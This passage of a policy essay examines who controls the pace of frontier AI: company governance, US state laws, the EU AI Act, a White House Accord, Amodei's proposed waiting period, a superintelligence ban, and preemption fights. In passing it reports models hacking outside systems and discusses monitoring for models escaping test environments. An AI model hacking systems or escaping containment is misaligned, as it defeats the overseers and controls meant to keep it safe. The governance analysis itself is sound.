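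The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI's business, has more direct power. Under the October 2025 restructuring, it appoints all the company's directors and can remove them. Its safety committee can halt a release, and on safety questions the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' profits. But the Foundation's directors choose their own successors, and at the time of the restructuring nearly all of them also sat on the company's board, so they would have had to restrain themselves.

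Neither body reserves a seat for the public or holds elections. The elected attorneys general of California and Delaware come closest to representing the public at OpenAI. They negotiated terms of the restructuring and oversee the Foundation as a charity. Google and Meta have no comparable body, and Zuckerberg alone controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta.

### Why the questions stop at behavior

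| Method | Could it change a release date? | A capability target? | A spending plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public constitution | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's grants and surveys | No | No | No |
| Stanford's forum on agents | No | As advice on uses | No |
| Global Dialogues and Weval | As advice | As advice, through tests | No |
| DeepMind's budget exercise | No | No | Only an imaginary one |
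| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Yes, through directors | Yes, through directors | Yes, through directors |
| OpenAI Foundation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Members of the public can at most advise on pace through these exercises, and they aren't part of either of the two bodies with power over it. Companies have some reasons for limiting the public's role. Anthis and colleagues point out that some policy choices require technical training or private information that companies can't readily share. A release date is a trade secret, and test results could help someone misuse a model. OpenAI says its participants judged single conversations without weighing wider effects, so it wants more deliberation and expert input before making more consequential changes. A company that let the public slow it down would also fall behind any rival that didn't. Anthropic made much the same argument when it dropped its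 promise to pause.

Critics reply that AI behavior is already too important for companies to settle alone. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale accuse companies of "private, unaccountable sovereignty" when they define truth for a global audience, and call for regulation as well as participation. *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, argues that labs alone shouldn't decide how agents evolve. The organization wants public input to be a routine part of model release decisions by 2027. That deadline is ambitious for an organization that depends on cooperation from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among its partners.

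Secrecy is a weaker obstacle to public input than it seems. Anthropic already gives some outside evaluators the same access as an employee, and a small panel of randomly chosen citizens could work under similar confidentiality rules. The public could also set conditions in advance, such as a minimum of six months between the end of safety tests and a release, without seeing any secrets. OpenAI's point about single conversations is a fair criticism of its own survey, but a deliberative poll would let people weigh the wider effects.

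The objection about competition is harder to answer, because a company that was the only one to adopt the six-month rule might lose customers without slowing the industry much. It could still ask the question, publish the answer, and promise to follow it if its main rivals did the same. Asking would cost about as much as the forum on agents. No frontier developer appears to have done this.

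## What can governments do, and do they follow public opinion?

A company that slows down alone mostly sends customers to its rivals, but a government can bind every company. Fortune (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company to strengthen security before making them available. Officials used rules meant for exports because Congress had passed no law on when a model is safe enough to release.

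Governments have more predictable tools too, which differ in whether they change the pace of AI or its direction.

| Instrument | Mainly acts on | Gap it could narrow | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State disclosure and audit laws | Neither directly | Outcomes, by informing regulators and voters | In force in California, due in New York and Illinois in 2027 |
| European Union's AI Act | Pace of deployment | Outcomes | In force for general-purpose models |
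| White House Accord | Neither directly | Outcomes, if companies later agree to slow down | Signed, voluntary |
| Wait before a new model helps build the next | Pace | Outcomes | Proposed |
| Ban on superintelligence | Pace and direction | Outcomes | Bill in Congress |
| Liability and consumer protection | Pace and direction | Aims | Lawsuits and investigations under way |
| Taxes and subsidies | Direction | Outcomes | US tax rules still favor software over staff |
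| Citizens' assemblies | Whatever a government asks about | Neither without further action | Apparently none on pace |
| Agreement with China | Pace | Outcomes | Hotline for incidents |

### Disclosure and audits

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. It also protects employees who report dangers and gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the financial news site The Paypers, reports that frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue will have 72 hours to report an incident and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls it the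 first state law to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028.

These laws work by giving people outside the company information they can act on. If a company has to publish its safety tests and then report an accident that the tests missed, customers may leave, investors may ask questions, and legislators may write a stricter law. An audit also makes it harder for a company to claim it ran tests that it didn't.

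But a company could comply fully by announcing that it tests each model for one week and then doing so. The fines are also small. Even the smallest company that New York covers earns $1 million in less than 18 hours. The laws are still worth having, because regulators need information about the pace of AI deployment before they can regulate it.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives regulators more power. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and guard against theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

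Americans may benefit from these rules without having voted for them, because a company that sells the same model on both continents has little reason to test it only for Europeans. Regulation can also mean that Europeans get products later. Google released its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, about two months after most of the world. The Act affects development less than deployment, because it applies mainly to models on the European market, and a company can keep training stronger ones in California. In November 2025, after complaints about the burden on business, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring.

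### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most developers use. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, did not sign.

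The Accord calls for four layers of control.

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. This covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and the company should make sure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
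3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

If a model escapes from its test environment, the monitoring should record the escape. If nobody reads the record, the internal team should notice, and if that team is careless or afraid of its managers, the auditor should tell the board. Banks arrange their controls in a similar way, so that no one is the only person checking their own work.

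The agreement is voluntary, and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, though the signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing." Amodei told reporters it was only "a start," while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility."

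The layers inside a company depend on its executives' willingness to listen. Basu recounts that on the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The auditor and the board committee are meant to catch this kind of failure, but no law stops a company from choosing an undemanding auditor. The Accord also sets no limit on speed. The auditors may be its most useful part for controlling pace, because they could later confirm that companies were keeping any agreement to slow down.

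Other federal measures have been just as light. In June, Trump signed an order on reviewing frontier models, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed, according to Fortune (2026). In August, the White House and the companies went over a voluntary framework for evaluating models, but the White House refused to publish it, so voters can't judge whether it reflects what they want. Fortune quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calling the secrecy "baffling." A few days after the Accord, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026).

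### A speed limit

In November, Amodei outlined five principles for a law that would go much further (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test every frontier model. The government could block a release, or even training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
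3. Every frontier company would give embedded evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own capabilities without human involvement.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The speed limit could be a waiting period. A company that had built a much stronger model would have to wait before using it to help build the next one, and Amodei suggests perhaps 60 to 90 days. For example, suppose a new model takes six months of work at today's speed, and each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. During the wait, researchers continue working with the older model. If nothing else limits progress, the models arrive as follows.

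| Months from now until | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First new model | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 10.0 | 10.2 | 11.0 |
| Third | 12.7 | 13.0 | 14.7 |
| Fourth | 14.4 | 14.9 | 17.3 |

The 90-day wait delays the second model by one month and the fourth by almost three, so it has little effect while progress is slow and more as progress speeds up. Without a wait, the gaps between models shrink so quickly that, in theory, infinitely many would arrive before month 18. A real laboratory would run short of chips and electricity first, but the rule is meant to prevent this kind of runaway process. With any wait, the number of models stays finite because no model can speed up research until its waiting period ends.

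A company could try to get around the rule by making many small improvements, none of them "significantly greater" than the last. Regulators would also have to know whether an engineer had asked the new model for advice, which they could hardly check without evaluators inside the company, so the fourth principle depends on the third. Only the fifth principle addresses the industry's pace directly, but it is the vaguest, because it leaves open how fast is too fast and who decides.

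Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own, which in this example would delay the fourth model by two weeks. It has also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work. Stanton quotes Amodei as saying the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents." If that is true, the delay is better evidence of a sincere wish for caution than the earlier pauses, which all followed accidents. But Anthropic can shorten either delay at any time. Amodei's outline is not yet a bill, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes an unenthusiastic reception outside Anthropic.

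### A ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A ban would work whether or not developers wanted to slow down, so it suits people who think the companies would build AI just as quickly without competitors.

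Superintelligence is hard to define because it doesn't exist yet. A law that banned only superintelligence itself might come too late, which is presumably why Sanders and Casar included precursors. But *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (*Reason*, 2026) argues that their definition would cover systems already in use. If that is right, the bill goes further than most Americans, who want to slow AI but not end it. The article also reports that Casar now calls a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress. That ban would be close to Amodei's speed limit but would have no end date. Neither ban has become law.

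### Making harm expensive

Liability changes companies' incentives. If a developer had to pay for all the harm it caused, an early release that was bad for society would usually be bad for the developer too. But no company can pay for a catastrophe, which is why $15 billion of the expected harm in the earlier example of an early release fell on everyone else.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would add punitive damages when an AI system caused a smaller accident that could easily have been a disaster. If a near miss had a 10 percent chance of occurring, a court would have to charge $150 billion for each one to recover the missing $15 billion (0.1 × 150). Judges would need to estimate how close a minor accident came to killing thousands of people, and many would refuse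 to base such a large sum on a guess.

Consumer protection law deals with more ordinary harms and is already in use. Tech Policy Press reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had misrepresented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. CBS News reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. These cases could affect the direction of deployment by changing how chatbots treat teenagers, but they will do little to slow it unless they become very expensive for the companies.

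### Paying for assistance instead of replacement

Governments could also steer AI through the tax system, by taxing wages less, taxing capital more, or subsidizing tools that help people do their jobs. The federal tax law of July 2025 lets companies immediately deduct the full cost of new equipment, such as servers, as they always could with salaries. But the tax system still favors buying software over employing a bookkeeper, because companies pay payroll tax only on wages.

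Lower payroll taxes are probably a safer choice than a subsidy for "assistance", which would encourage vendors to call their products assistants. Employers would still decide whether a person or a machine does each task, but taxes would no longer give them an extra reason to choose the machine. The government would have to raise the lost revenue elsewhere, and the tax cut would not slow AI down.

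### Asking a sample of citizens

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot to resemble the population. They hear from specialists, deliberate over several weekends and make recommendations. In 2017, 64 percent of an Irish assembly of 99 citizens favored allowing abortion without restriction as to reason. The government then called a referendum, and 66 percent of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban. Belgium gathered 60 randomly chosen citizens to discuss AI in 2024, but no national government appears to have asked an assembly how fast AI should advance.

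An assembly could be the best available way to find considered preferences, for much the same reasons as a deliberative poll. A government would also be free to ask about pace, which companies have avoided in their own forums. But 99 people who have spent five weekends on a subject no longer think like everyone else, and other voters may see no reason to defer to them. Ireland solved this by putting the decision to a referendum. Without such a step, a government can ignore the advice, as France's did with many of the 149 proposals from its climate convention of 2019–20. An assembly also takes months, during which companies may release another two or three models.

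### Agreements with China

People who oppose a slowdown most often point to China. They argue that if the United States holds its companies back and China doesn't, Chinese developers will build the strongest systems first, and an authoritarian government will gain the military and economic advantages. In their view, the world would then still face the risks of fast AI, but with worse people in charge of it. Even Amodei fears that authoritarian states will build the strongest systems first.

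How much the United States can slow down depends on how far ahead it is. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, estimates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that China's best downloadable model trails the best publicly available American models by about three months. In the example above, a 90-day wait caused a delay of nearly three months by the fourth model, which would use up the whole lead. Someone who thinks even a brief Chinese lead would be disastrous has good reason to oppose the wait on its own.

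Amodei's answer is to slow China too. Stanton reports that Amodei wants to combine domestic rules with strict limits on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, a block on Chinese access to data centers abroad, and better protection against theft. The United States has moved in this direction. Morrison Foerster reports that since November 19, 2026, the government has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. If these measures work, American companies can take extra time without losing their lead. But the measures could also push China to build its own chips and make it less willing to cooperate.

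The competition also gives China a reason to want limits. An AI system that escaped from a laboratory in either country could attack the other's networks. Each country might accept a slower pace if it could be sure the other had too. Inspectors could look for large data centers by their electricity use and check what the chips inside were doing, though this would be much harder than detecting nuclear tests from the tremors they cause.

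The two governments have so far agreed on much less. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps toward an incident reporting hotline with China and further cooperation. A hotline could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but it wouldn't affect how fast either side develops AI. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that the president turned down appeals for closer cooperation on safety despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping.

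### Who should write the rules?

Amodei's critics disagree about what is wrong with his plans. According to Axios, Sacks called the November proposals "regulatory capture," meaning that a company shapes the rules to serve itself. Testing and evaluators might cost every frontier company $100 million a year, which is 1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion but 20 percent for one that earns $500 million. The same rule can therefore protect the larger company.

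A limit on AI progress can also protect the leading company, depending on how legislators write it. Suppose its best model scores 100 on some measure and a rival's scores 80. If each company may improve by at most 20 points a year, the leader can stay 20 points ahead. If instead no model may score above 110, the rival can catch up. Sacks's charge is therefore fair against the first rule but weak against the second. Amodei's proposal for moderating the industry's pace doesn't specify either rule.

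Dave Karpf, writing after Amodei's September essay, thinks the industry should not police itself. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that he will revise them if they hinder the company. Banks have outside supervisors working beside their staff, as Amodei says, but only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay AI evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much will soon apply for those jobs, while any who earn the same from the industry's own funders will be reluctant to offend those funders. He compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

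Amodei's November essay addresses some of this. He now wants the law to require evaluators everywhere, and Stanton quotes his warning that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution." That leaves the question of who pays the evaluators, for which bank supervision offers a tested answer. The US agency that supervises national banks charges them fees and pays its examiners itself, so a bank can't reward a friendly examiner with a higher salary. The bank can still offer the examiner a job later, but a rule against moving directly from evaluator to employee would make that harder. Karpf would also use existing laws, citing former FTC chair Lina Khan's view that the FTC could be much more aggressive.

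Sacks and Karpf both suspect that Anthropic's proposals serve its own interests. Sacks would respond with fewer rules, and Karpf with rules that companies have less part in writing. Anthropic's private requests are good evidence for judging between the two.

### The leaked draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, finds it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill. Both would have outside evaluators examine companies for catastrophic risks, but under Anthropic's draft, they could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that the evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.

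The draft would also have made it hard to stop a dangerous model. It differed sharply from what Amodei proposed six weeks later.

| Question | Leaked draft | Amodei's November principles |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate a model? | Evaluators who certify themselves | Government agencies or organizations they license |
| Who can block a model? | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it | The government, through a defined administrative process |
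| Does it limit pace? | No | Yes, through a waiting period and industry-wide limits |

The court would have decided "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. It would have had to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not mention the harm from failing to block it. The draft would also have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risks. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry." *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes the company as on the defensive.

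Anthropic soon promised to change the draft bill, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, explained that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's published framework as a bill. He admitted that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and said the ideas about pacing were too new to put into law yet. Zvi Mowshowitz replied that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what is in it. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he calls it a very bad sign that Anthropic was still offering this text in September. In December, Amodei said that he had not read the draft and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative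 Text*.

The draft is what one would expect if Anthropic's calls for a slowdown were insincere. It is also better evidence of what Anthropic wants than an essay, because Anthropic didn't expect the public to read it. But Anthropic may have been protecting itself. The government had taken two of its models off the market in June, and Hashim sees the draft as an attempt to guard against a capricious administration. A company could want strict rules and still want a judge between itself and officials it distrusts. The draft also had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, on models that escape containment, and on the risks of automating AI research, and a company that only wanted speed would have left those out. Anthropic could settle the question by circulating a second draft that includes the waiting period.

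### The fight over state laws

Preemption is when a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. AI companies would rather follow one set of rules than fifty, and a single standard would give voters in every state a say. But if Congress overrides strict state laws and puts little in their place, companies face fewer rules than before.

Congress has tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but Republicans tried again in November, as Quinlan (2025) describes in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. In December, Trump warned the states not to regulate AI. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that they were increasingly doing so anyway. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt since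 that December. It argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state laws, as Broadband Breakfast reports in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC has a strong case where Congress hasn't given an agency that power, because an executive order is not an act of Congress.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a compromise called the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected the bill within hours. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced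 AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July with Trahan among its cosponsors, is a smaller bill drawn from the larger one (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It would set national standards for transparency, audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It would also override the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, but not laws on child safety. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

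### Does policy follow opinion?

The public has had more success in stopping Congress from acting on AI than in getting it to act. Voters opposed the proposed ban on state AI regulation three to one, and the Senate dropped it almost unanimously. Most Americans also think the government is doing too little to regulate AI, but Congress has still not passed a law on frontier models.

For *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes to national policy, then checked whether the government made each change within four years. They estimated support for each change among middle-income people and among affluent people, meaning those richer than nine-tenths of the population, and recorded which side the major interest groups took. After accounting for the views of the affluent and the interest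 groups, they found that the views of middle-income people had almost no separate effect. The government made about 18 percent of the changes that a fifth of affluent people favored, and about 45 percent of those that four-fifths favored.

Critics question whether the method can separate the influence of middle-income people from that of the rich. Omar Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, argues that it badly underestimates the influence of middle-income people, whose views closely track those of the rich. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90 percent of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle 47 percent. Middle-income voters therefore often get the policies they want, though perhaps only because richer people want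 them too.

For AI, it matters more how often majorities fail to get the changes they want. Gilens and Page found that even when 80 percent of the public wanted a new policy, the government adopted it within four years only about 43 percent of the time. So Congress's failure to slow AI down is normal, and doesn't by itself show that companies have bought its inaction. But inaction favors developers, because they keep choosing the pace of deployment when Congress does nothing.

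They have also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and favors light national rules. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger safeguards. The industry's money is on both sides, though unequally. The number of winners each group supported would not show what its money achieved, because committees tend to back candidates who would win anyway. Money can also influence legislators without changing any election result, if they avoid a subject to keep a rich committee out of their race.

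Democrats, who had done more than Republicans to call for regulation, won in November and will hold both chambers of Congress from January 2027. A spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, promised to make AI a top priority. AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), so the vote was probably not a clear message about it. But Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that voters had sent a message that they are "unhappy about AI," and investors expected consequences. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote.

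Trump can veto whatever the new Congress passes. Overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, which would require support from many Republicans. Steven Cohen, who teaches public affairs at Columbia University, thinks an override is unlikely. The libertarian Cato Institute welcomes the veto as a chance for what it calls sensible, light-touch regulation (Londono, 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*). A bill mild enough for Trump to sign might look much like the FRONTIER Act, which would give regulators more information about how fast the companies are moving but would not make any of them slow down.
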